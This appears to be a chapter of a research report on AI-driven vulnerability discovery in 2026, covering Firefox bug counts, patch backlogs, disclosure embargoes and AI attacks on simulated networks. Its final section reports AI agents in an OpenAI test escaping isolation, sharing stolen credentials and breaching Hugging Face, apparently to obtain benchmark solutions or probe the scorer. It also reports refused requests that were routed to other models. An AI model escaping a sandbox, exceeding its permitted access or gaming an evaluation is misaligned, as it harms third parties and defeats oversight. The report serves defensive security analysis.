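Firefox's older versions help date the October bugs. Mozilla maintains extended-support versions, which receive security fixes but few new features. Clubic's *Firefox 159 est là et corrige 167 failles de sécurité* reports that 145 vulnerabilities were fixed at the same time in the version based on Firefox 153, and 80 in the one based on Firefox 115, which came out in July 2023. If these are among the 167 fixed in Firefox 159, at least 48% of the 167 were over three years old, so they were already in the code when Mythos Preview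 searched it in April. At most 22, or 13%, were newer than Firefox 153, which came out in July 2026.

These 80 old bugs are the best evidence that the April search left many bugs unfound. Mythos Preview may have looked at the faulty code and missed them, or later searches may have been the first to reach some of that code, since Mozilla wrote in May that it was still scanning mainly selected files and functions. Either way, an attacker who searched that code first could have found the same bugs.

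Other companies' searches found more vulnerabilities. Firefox 159 fixed 41 high-severity vulnerabilities that OpenAI had reported, 34 of them credited to its Codex Security agent. In November, OpenAI said its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). These may include some of the 41 fixed in Firefox 159.

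Attack code for Firefox also continued to appear. In July, Mozilla fixed two critical flaws for which someone had already published exploit code, according to The Hacker News' *Firefox, Chrome, Adobe, and VMware Updates Fix Multiple Critical Security Flaws* (2026). Mozilla knew of no attacks that used these flaws.

### Mozilla's claim that the bugs are finite

In April, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, said that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. He also told Wired that, as far as Mozilla could tell, automated techniques could now cover "the full space of vulnerability-inducing bugs", a remark Jacobs repeats in *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150*.

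ETV Bharat's *Mozilla Uses Claude Mythos To Find Hundreds Of Bugs In Firefox Browser* (2026) gives more of Mozilla's reasoning. Attackers had an advantage as long as people could find bugs that machines could not, because an attacker could spend months looking for one bug while a defender had to find them all. Mythos Preview seems to close that gap, as Mozilla had seen no type of bug that people could find and the model could not. Mozilla also doubts that future models will find entirely new types, because programmers design Firefox in separate parts that people can understand.

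Even if all this is true, Mozilla may not be close to finding the last bug. Any program has a finite number of bugs, but the number can be very large and developers keep adding to it. An expert who understands a bug once someone points it out might never have found it alone. Mozilla's sample also contains none of the bugs that the searches missed.

By May, Mozilla was more cautious. It wrote that "we haven't bottomed on all the latent bugs in Firefox", but said it was pleased with the trajectory. The later releases support this caution.

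### Estimating the bugs that nobody found

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then checking what share of a second catch is marked. The same method, called capture–recapture, can estimate how many bugs a program has.

Suppose two searchers independently examine the same version of a program. One finds 100 bugs, the other finds 80, and 20 of these are the same. The second searcher found 20 of the first searcher's 100 bugs, or 20%. If the second searcher also found 20% of all the bugs in the program, there must be 80 / 0.2 = 400. The general formula is

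total = (first count × second count) / number in common

Together, the two searchers found 160 different bugs, so about 240 would remain.

This estimate assumes that every bug is equally easy to find. Real bugs vary enormously, as Böhme and Falk argued for fuzzing. Here is a program with far more bugs that would produce the same results:

| | Number of bugs | First searcher finds | Second searcher finds | Both find |
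|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy bugs | 100 | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| Hard bugs | 5,000 | 50 | 40 | 0.4 |
| Total | 5,100 | 100 | 80 | about 20 |

The formula still gives about 400 bugs, although the program has 5,100. Nearly all the overlap comes from the easy bugs, so the searchers look more thorough than they are. Bugs that neither searcher can find don't affect the estimate, however many there are. Shared blind spots are a particular concern with language models, because different companies train them on much of the same text and often check the models' findings with the same sanitizers.

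The estimate can also be too high if the searchers look in different places. In Firefox 159, Mozilla's team found 12 of the 13 sandbox escapes and OpenAI found none. Searchers who specialise like this will rarely find the same bug, even if few bugs remain.

To make this estimate, two teams would have to search the same frozen version of Firefox and compare their complete lists of bugs. Firefox's release counts aren't enough, because a later search can't find a bug that Mozilla has already fixed. Mozilla and OpenAI could run the two searches, though they would need to keep the results secret until the fixes reached users.

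### Whether a fix takes anything away from attackers

The question is older than language models. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla, who later became Firefox's chief technology officer, doubted that searching for vulnerabilities was worthwhile. He argued that finding and fixing a bug helps only if an attacker would otherwise have found it, and that if bugs are plentiful, attackers will usually find different ones. Attackers can also learn from a published fix how to attack everyone who has not installed it. Rescorla examined records of published vulnerabilities and could not rule out that people kept finding them at a constant rate for years, as if the supply were not shrinking.

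Much of his argument depends on how often two people find the same bug. In the RAND data, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of a private group's vulnerabilities in a typical year. *Taking Stock* (2017), by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in software including Firefox, Chrome and Android, and estimated that at least two people independently discovered 15–20% of them within a year.

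The two studies measured different things. A group that keeps its exploits secret, like the one in the RAND data, has reason to choose bugs that others are unlikely to find. Herr, Schneier and Morris counted duplicates among bugs reported to software makers by people who often looked in the same places with similar tools.

Of every 100 bugs fixed, someone else would have found about 6 within a year at RAND's rate, or 15 to 20 at the higher rate. Neither figure separates attackers from other finders. The overlap could be far greater if attackers and defenders run the same model on the same file, as the two duplicate discoveries in OpenSSL and the duplicate reports to Linux's maintainers suggest. A higher overlap weakens Rescorla's objection because each fix is then more likely to remove a bug that an attacker would have used, though the fix protects only users who install it.

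Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found evidence of depletion in *Milk or Wine* (2006), a study of 7.5 years of OpenBSD. They separated old code from new, which avoids much of the problem with total counts. About 62% of the reported vulnerabilities were already in the code when the study period began, and reports of these old flaws became significantly less frequent over time. The decline was slow, though, and the old flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years.

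That study could only measure whether the flaws that people were finding at the time were running out. The TCP flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD dates from 1998, so it went unreported for nearly the whole study period. But the worst the model found in a thousand runs on OpenBSD was a crash, so the system's long audits may have removed most of its more dangerous flaws, even though they missed this one.

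### When both sides search more

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that when attackers and defenders both invest more in contests like the search for vulnerabilities, the growing investment can help attackers at first and defenders later.

A simple version of the model has 100 bugs and two sides that each independently find a share *p* of them. The attacker can use a bug only if the defender has not found and fixed it, so the attacker has about 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) usable bugs. As both sides search more, this number rises until *p* reaches 50%. It then falls, because the defender has already fixed most of the bugs the attacker finds.

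This assumes that every fix reaches users before an attack. If only half of them do, the formula becomes 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*/2), and the result is very different:

| Share that each side finds | Usable bugs if all fixes arrive in time | Usable bugs if half do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |

In the last column, better search favours the attacker throughout. It eventually favours defenders only if more than half of the fixes arrive in time, so whether automated search helps defenders depends at least as much on patching as on the supply of bugs.

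Even nine usable bugs are a problem, since an attacker may need only one. If each side finds 99% of the bugs and every fix arrives in time, the attacker still has about a 63% chance of having at least one that works. Layered defences lower that chance. If half of the bugs give control of a sandboxed process, the other half allow an escape from the sandbox, and an attack needs one of each, the chance falls to about 15%.

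When attackers and defenders use the same model, they no longer find bugs independently, so the side that searches first has a large advantage, as with fuzzing. Mozilla had that advantage with Mythos Preview. The advantage shrinks when attackers get a stronger model or spend far more on the same one.

### Bugs in new code

Developers add bugs whenever they add code. In the earlier example they added 20 a month, and with the better search the number of hidden bugs settled at 100. Suppose AI tools let the same developers write five times as much code with the same rate of mistakes. They would then add 100 bugs a month, and with the same search the number of hidden bugs would settle at 500.

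At most 13% of Firefox's bugs in October were newer than July, so new code does not seem to have been their main source. By contrast, a study cited by Kato and colleagues attributed 77% of OSS-Fuzz bugs to recent additions. Fuzzers had already searched the old code for years, so most of the bugs they could still find were in new code. Language models were, in effect, searching much of the old code for the first time. If the old bugs run out, new bugs will account for a larger share of those found.

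Mozilla has warned that programs could become too complex for people to understand as AI takes on more of the development, according to ETV Bharat. Its argument that models will not find entirely new types of bugs depends on people being able to understand the code. If they no longer can, the bugs may become more complex as quickly as the search improves.

Defenders can also search new code before they release it. Mozilla planned to have its system scan each change as developers submit it. The results of the AI Cyber Challenge suggest that models do this well. If a scan caught 80% of the 100 new bugs each month, only 20 would reach users, and the number of hidden bugs would return to 100.

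A change of design can prevent a whole type of attack, including attacks through code not yet written. JavaScript objects take their default behaviour from shared objects called prototypes. In recent years, researchers escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by altering prototypes that a more privileged part of the browser relied on. Mozilla stopped fixing these cases one at a time and made the prototypes unchangeable by default. Its engineers found in the logs of the 2026 searches that the models had tried this route many times and that the change had blocked them.

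## Fixing what automated search finds

Mozilla could repair Firefox quickly because it was searching its own code and had plenty of people to work on the flaws it found. Most open-source projects depend on a few maintainers, often volunteers, who receive reports from strangers. Anthropic's Project Glasswing has searched many such projects with Claude models, and its published figures are the best record of how many flaws maintainers then fix.

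### From candidates to patches

By 22 May 2026, Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. According to Anthropic, reviewers (nearly always outside security firms) had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 (91%) as real. They agreed that 1,094 of the 1,752 (62%) were high or critical. If the unchecked ones are similar, the 6,202 include nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities.

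Anthropic had reported a different group of 1,596 flaws, of all severities, to maintainers, who had patched 97 of them, or 6%. Dividing the 97 patches by the 23,019 candidates would make maintainers look much slower than they were, because nobody had told them about 93% of the candidates.

Maintainers fixed the serious flaws first. They had patched 75 of the 530 that counted as high or critical (14%), but only 22 of the other 1,066 (2%).

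The next table compares these figures with the latest ones from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). It covers flaws of all severities, so the 1,726 confirmed flaws in May, reported in eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026), are not the same group as the 1,587 above.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
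| Confirmed by reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The comparison is rough because the November figures include findings from other Claude models. Anthropic also lowered some totals in November because, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026), many of the flaws it had reported duplicated its other findings.

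Many real flaws have not reached maintainers. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of them. Some of the remaining 4,147 were already known or not worth fixing. Anthropic says it has not reported many of the others because it lacks the capacity.

### How fast the backlog grows

Tuskira, a security vendor, estimated from the May figures that Anthropic was reporting about 25 flaws a day while maintainers were publicly fixing about 1.5. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* gives the ratio as about 16.5 to 1. At those rates, the number of open flaws would grow by about 23.5 a day, or about 2,100 over 90 days.

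The ratio matches Anthropic's data, since it is 1,596 divided by 97. But Help Net Security describes all 1,596 flaws as verified, when 1,129 of them had gone to maintainers without an outside check. Some of those may not be real flaws, in which case maintainers would have nothing to patch.

The ratio also comes from a programme that was only about nine weeks old. Suppose Anthropic reports 25 flaws a day and maintainers fix each one exactly 60 days later. After 63 days, Anthropic has reported 1,575 flaws, and maintainers have fixed only the 75 from the first three days. That is 21 reports per fix, worse than Tuskira's ratio, even though maintainers will fix every flaw. The backlog then stays at 1,500 because maintainers fix flaws as fast as Anthropic reports them.

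An early average can make patching look faster than it is. Anthropic wrote in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only flaws that already had a patch, it leaves out the ones that take longer to patch.

The November figures allow a better estimate. In the 164 days after 22 May, Anthropic reported about 3,500 more flaws and maintainers patched 532 more. That is about 21 reports and 3.2 patches a day, or 6.6 reports per patch. This ratio is better than May's, as expected if many fixes were still in progress then. But the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At the same patching rate, maintainers would take almost four years to clear that backlog, even if Anthropic stopped reporting flaws.

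Slow starts do not explain the whole backlog. By November, maintainers had known about all 1,596 flaws in the May total for more than five months. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, 967 would still have no known fix.

Some of the flaws counted as open may already be fixed, because maintainers often correct a flaw without publishing an advisory. Anthropic has to look for these fixes itself and thinks it misses some. If it missed half of all patches, maintainers would have fixed 25% of the reported flaws by November instead of 12%. The count also includes false alarms, duplicates that Anthropic has not yet noticed, and real bugs that maintainers have decided not to fix. The number of dangerous flaws still open is therefore lower than 4,458, but the published figures do not allow a good estimate of how much lower.

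### The strain on maintainers

Anthropic is only one of many sources of reports. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimates that a popular project used to receive two or three bug reports a week, and a less popular one about one a month. Some projects now get hundreds at once. Many submitters cannot answer a maintainer's questions because an AI agent found the flaw and they do not understand it.

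Even a good report takes time to read. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-editing program, estimates 30 minutes to an hour per report, according to *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026) in the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. At that rate, reading 200 reports would take 100 to 200 hours, before any time spent on fixes. Several maintainers have asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that their processes were "bursting at the seams".

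Private reporting makes this worse because reporters cannot see what others have already sent. If ten people run similar models on the same code, a maintainer may have to read about the same flaw ten times. Evans (2026), in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub*, reports that researchers are using GitHub's private channel on a record scale. The Linux kernel's developers instead made their channel for such reports public, according to the blog post *AI Bug Reports Are Drowning Open Source*. Reporters can then check for duplicates, but attackers can read the reports too.

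On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities under its bounty programme for open-source software. Google said that "the vast majority" of the automated submissions were not valid (ITPro, *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions*, 2026) and promised an update in early 2027. Curl had ended its bounty in January for much the same reason.

The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws in open-source projects, has paused its payouts. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes HackerOne, which handles the reports, as saying that the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them has shifted. Most projects now need more people to fix the flaws that are found.

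Models can write both reports and patches, but maintainers still have to check the patches. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026) describes a test by the security company 1Password in which 49.3% of AI-written patches left at least one way to exploit the flaw. Another 20.1% fixed the flaw but changed how the program behaved, and only 26% were clean. The patches were much better when the researchers gave the model background information about the program. Maintainers have that information, but providing it takes more of their time.

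### How a patch gives away the bug

Open-source developers usually publish a fix in their code before most users can install it, and anyone can compare the new code with the old. In the photo viewer, the patch adds a line that limits the copied caption to 64 bytes. Even if the developers describe the change as routine, an attacker who sees that line learns that older versions copy captions of any length, and where in the code they do it.

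Attackers have long studied patches, but turning one into an exploit took skill and time. Mythos Preview did it for one Linux flaw in less than a day for under $2,000, compared with the 22 days RAND's specialists typically needed. An attacker who earns an average of $10 per victim, as in the hotel example, would need 200 victims to break even on a $2,000 exploit and 2,200 to break even on the specialist's. Failed attempts would raise both numbers.

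An attacker may be able to work out an exploit without seeing the patch. In August 2026, the developer Anil Madhavapeddy described a flaw in which disguised file paths can let a visitor read files outside a website's own folder. About ten minutes after the fix became visible, a website began receiving requests that tested for this kind of flaw, according to Willison (2026). Madhavapeddy then found that his AI agents could work out the exploit from a rough idea of the problem. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes him as saying he could have used it "well before the public patch was available". When Claude Fable refused the task, he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro.

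The requests are weak evidence, because automated scanners constantly test websites for this common type of flaw. The experiment is more convincing, although Madhavapeddy knew there was something to find.

### Whether to keep flaws secret

Coordinated disclosure depends on an embargo, a period when everyone who knows about a flaw keeps it secret. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (October 2026) summarises Madhavapeddy's argument that embargoes have become less effective and that projects need to patch and release faster.

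Bachmeyer (2026) argues in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that developers should refuse embargoes on any flaw that a language model found. He points to a case in which several groups using language models reported the same flaw while the first report was still secret. An attacker could have found it the same way and told nobody. If secrecy slows the repair, he thinks developers should fix such flaws in public as fast as they can.

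The disagreement depends on how much faster a public repair is and how likely attackers are to find the flaw during an embargo. Suppose a repair takes 60 days in secret and 5 days in public, where more people can help. A public repair gives attackers 5 days to use the flaw. An embargo gives them no time if none of them finds it, and an average of 30 days if one does, assuming that the discovery is equally likely on any day. The embargo therefore gives attackers more time on average only if the chance that one of them finds the flaw is above 5/30, or about 17%.

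If RAND's rediscovery rate of under 1% in 90 days held, embargoes would clearly be worthwhile. The rate is probably higher when attackers and defenders use similar models, but nobody has measured it. A calculation based on RAND's rate also favours public repair too much, because publishing a flaw reveals it to every attacker at once, not just to the one who would have found it in secret.

Many repairs cannot be finished in five days. Fixing two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, took about two months in 2026. When a PHP program ran out of memory, it could leave behind half-finished data that PHP later treated as complete. The PHP Foundation had known about the underlying problem since 2024 but had found neither a way to exploit it nor a good way to fix it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026).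 The security company Calif, using OpenAI's tools, identified an exploitable flaw on 11 August 2026. Wiz, another security company, found a related one eight days later, according to a timeline that Willison (2026) quotes.

The PHP Foundation had left the bug unfixed partly because it seemed too difficult to exploit. A researcher at Wiz said that no attacker could have exploited it, "at least, not a human one", according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. Other projects probably have records of similar bugs that maintainers set aside because they judged the difficulty by what people could do. An attacker with a strong model could search those records instead of the code.

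About 15 people worked on the repair for several weeks, according to UA.News' *AI found a longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early*. News of the flaws leaked only near the end, after more people had received a warning. A consultant who had not heard about the embargo posted the flaws' identifiers online on 20 October. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that the security company Chainguard then published its own fix more than six hours early. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, believed attackers were already trying to use the flaws, but others involved in the repair disputed his evidence, according to 24 Chasa's *Изкуственият интелект откри критичен пропуск в програмния език PHP*.

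PHP moved its release forward by a day, to 21 October. Cloudflare, which protects many websites, saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement and tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it. Attempts later reached millions, rising sharply after Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit. By then patches were available, and Cloudflare had been blocking known attacks since about nine hours before the announcement. The PHP Foundation said three days later that it had seen no successful attack, although Amazon reported that attackers were broadly exploiting the flaw. Although the embargo leaked, it gave defenders two months to prepare, time that attackers could also have used if the repair had been public.

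An embargo also needs an end date, or maintainers have little reason to hurry. Anthropic's policy sets a 90-day limit but allows 14-day extensions and broader exceptions, according to the security company VulnCheck. Hundreds of flaws are older than 90 days and have no known fix, so Anthropic must either publish flaws that attackers could use immediately or let the deadline pass without publishing them.

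A patch protects only the computers that install it. When PHP released its patches, 73% of PHP installations were running versions that no longer received fixes, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). OpenJDK fixed a serious Java flaw on 17 November, but GitLab's *Java4Shell* (2026) shows that two days later Red Hat's Linux and the stable versions of Debian still had no patched package. Companies also need to test patches, which can break other things. Tuskira estimates that three to five months pass between a private report and a fix running in a company's systems. It advises companies to start with the machines attackers can reach. In its example of a flaw in the web server nginx, only 3 of a company's 1,200 servers are open to the public, run the vulnerable feature and have no other protection.

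### Which responses have produced fixes

GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, tried sending maintainers fewer and better reports. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot that reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects, including ImageMagick. A Microsoft model searched the code, GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers confirmed each flaw by hand and proposed a fix.

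By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, or 56%, compared with 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported. The comparison favours the pilot because all six of its projects had received money from a GitHub fund for open-source security, while Anthropic's reports went to 680 projects. The pilot's organisers also chose which findings to send, and some of the thousands they left out may be real flaws.

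According to 商傳媒, the checking took about two days per project. If one person did this work at $1,000 a day, it would cost $12,000 for all six projects, or about $220 per fixed flaw. If all seven researchers worked both days, it would cost $84,000, or about $1,500 per fixed flaw. Doing the same for Anthropic's 680 projects would take 1,360 to 9,520 person-days. A few large companies could afford that, but the maintainers would still have to find time to review and release the fixes.

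Only 14 of the 55 fixes had reached an official release. The other 41 did not yet protect people who install only official releases, and attackers could already study any that the maintainers had not kept private.

Companies that search their own code can avoid much of this delay. They do not need to persuade a volunteer or negotiate an embargo, and they can pay engineers to fix the flaws. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched its Claude Security tool, companies used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is about 100 a day, compared with 1.5 a day for the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects. Anthropic does not say how serious the 2,100 were or how many flaws the companies found but left open.

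Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its products in March 2026, 167 in April, 400 in August and 966 in September, according to TechRadar. Part of the increase came from Microsoft's own search system, MDASH, in which some AI agents look for flaws and others try to refute the findings. The system then tries to prove that the remaining flaws are real. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft's MDASH AI System Finds 16 Windows Flaws Fixed in Patch Tuesday* (2026), MDASH found 16 of the flaws that Microsoft fixed in May, including two critical ones in Windows' networking code. As with Firefox, the increase in fixes probably comes from better searching rather than worse code. But customers now have to test and install far more changes each month, and attackers can study every one of them.

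Several groups of companies have offered to do repairs for open-source projects or to pay for help. In March 2026, AI and cloud companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI pledged $12.5 million to two open-source security initiatives. At $1,000 a day, that would pay for 12,500 days of specialist work, more than the higher estimate for checking Anthropic's 680 projects. But the Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman says in ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source ‘AI slop’ reports* that "grant funding alone" will not solve the problem and that maintainers need help processing reports.

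IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat started a repair service called Lightwell in June, backed by $5 billion and 20,000 engineers. By October it had fixed over 400 previously unknown flaws in Java libraries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (2026). Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that the companies have not named the libraries or given the severity of the flaws, so outsiders cannot judge how much the fixes matter. Lightwell's engineers adapt each fix to the older versions that customers still use, so customers can install it without a risky upgrade. Non-customers have to wait for the public version of each fix. Until then, a customer could compare the old library with the patched one and work out a flaw that still affects non-customers.

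Athena, a coalition led by Chainguard, collects findings from many companies, removes duplicates and prepares fixes under embargo. Chainguard (2026) announced in July that Athena had processed more than 40,000 vulnerabilities in three weeks, but did not say how many it had fixed. Security companies in the coalition learn about flaws early so that they can block attacks before a patch exists, as Cloudflare did for PHP. This protects more users but also means more people could leak the details. If each organisation that receives a warning independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 10 organisations and 63% with 100.

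## Attacks on whole networks, simulated and real

Attackers can still break into an organisation that installs every patch. They can steal an employee's password, find an account with more access than it needs, or start from an unimportant computer and work towards an important one. But an organisation has monitoring software and staff who can notice intruders and shut them out. Tests on simulated networks measure whether a model can combine many small weaknesses to reach something valuable. So far they provide much less evidence about whether it can do so unnoticed.

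### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack on this network as 32 steps in nine stages, ending with the theft of sensitive data from a protected database. The model has to scout the network, exploit software, steal credentials, move between machines and reverse-engineer a program. AISI estimates that the full attack would take human experts about 20 hours.

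The April results come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and the May results from Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

| Model | Month of report | Complete attacks | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
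| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | not reported |

The Decoder reports that the two Mythos Preview results come from different versions of the model. With only ten runs each, the difference could easily be luck. If both versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 37% of the time.

Small gains in reliability at each step greatly increase the chance of finishing a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard, raising a model's success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the share of attacks it finishes, from 30% to 60%.

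The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed every time, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so its failures showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

Neither network had anyone defending it. AISI notes that the simulations also lacked defensive tools and did not penalize models for actions that would set off alarms. It concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them.

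Defenders could lower the completion rate considerably. Suppose each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting someone who then shut the attacker out. About 19% of otherwise successful attacks would go unnoticed, so a completion rate of 60% would fall to about 12%. A model that tried to stay hidden might do better, but the simulation gave models no reason to hide.

### A better-protected network

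AISI's next published test, Zero Energy, had stronger protection but still no defenders who could respond. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated research company with separate networks for office work, administration and research. Its computers ran endpoint protection, which automatically blocks suspicious programs. Unlike in The Last Ones, AISI had not planted a route through the network, so it did not know beforehand whether one existed. The model started without a login and had to obtain the secret that gave control of the research network.

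*OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Given its 12 successes, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate is unlikely to be below about 78%. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

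AISI made the test easier by mistake when it set up a router incorrectly, which let the models reach protected internal systems without first taking over the computers that faced the outside. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects some login secrets, because the feature did not work well inside the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most real companies use.

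Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The test had no security team, but it may still be fairly realistic for organisations that have nobody monitoring their networks at night.

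In April, AISI said it would build simulations with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) describes FrontierCyber, a benchmark by the company Irregular that instead tests models on real phones, databases and live networks with their normal defences on. Irregular published the benchmark's design in June 2026. Evidence about how human defenders fare against many AI agents comes mostly from an unplanned attack.

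### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, the exploitation benchmark described earlier, with some of the models' safeguards turned off. The AI agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best account of how many agents took part. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, conducted the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. METR had to rely on AI tools that it describes as often unreliable for much of the analysis, and a small part of the activity was missing from its data.

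Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from 9 to 13 July, according to the company's summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* show that almost 5,000 came on the first two days, when the agents were still preparing. On 11 July, the busiest day, the agents averaged one action every 11 seconds.

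The agents were more effective than 700 separate attackers would have been, because they shared what they found. OpenAI reports that one agent found credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them for the others. Agents working on different tasks then reused stolen credentials and repeated each other's techniques. The earlier formula for repeated attempts assumes that attempts are independent, but here one agent's success raised the others' chances.

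#### What gave way

The agents got into Hugging Face through two flaws in the system that processes datasets uploaded by users. One let a specially made dataset read files on Hugging Face's servers, including some that contained passwords and keys. The other made a server run commands hidden in a dataset's settings.

From then on, the agents relied mostly on credentials and configuration mistakes. noze singles out three:

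- an account shared between systems that had full administrator rights by mistake
- a key for creating valid login tokens, stored where a hijacked program could read it
- a key to the company's private network, left on a server that ran users' data

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code in 41 of the programs that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code in one program to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. OpenAI concludes that agents can successfully attack "hardened production environments". "Hardened" overstates how well protected Hugging Face was, because an account had administrator rights it should not have had, which is a common mistake.

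The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared related to the benchmark and a similar one. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets. The agents changed code in a private repository and proposed merging the change, but nobody accepted it. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. Most of the company's data was of little use for either goal, so the limited damage is a poor guide to what a thief with the same access would have taken.

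#### How the victim noticed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company discovered the attack through a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company cut the attackers' network access on Monday 13 July. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* says the agents were inside for about two and a half days and rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed one path.

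According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools raised alerts during the attack, but nobody treated them as urgent enough or connected them in time. Much of the attack happened over a weekend. The response might have been fast enough against a human intruder, but it was too slow for this one, which needed 13 hours. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

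Hugging Face used AI agents to read the logs and work out what had happened, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers.

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that an AI agent system was responsible but not which model the system used or who had run it. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own test until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. It had missed earlier opportunities, including on 27 June, when its monitoring flagged unusual activity from an ExploitGym test but the on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary.

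### What criminals and states have done

The Hugging Face intrusion shows that AI agents can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in a real company's systems, but it is not evidence that criminals or governments are doing this. The agents had reduced safeguards and very large computing budgets, and one of the models was never intended for release.

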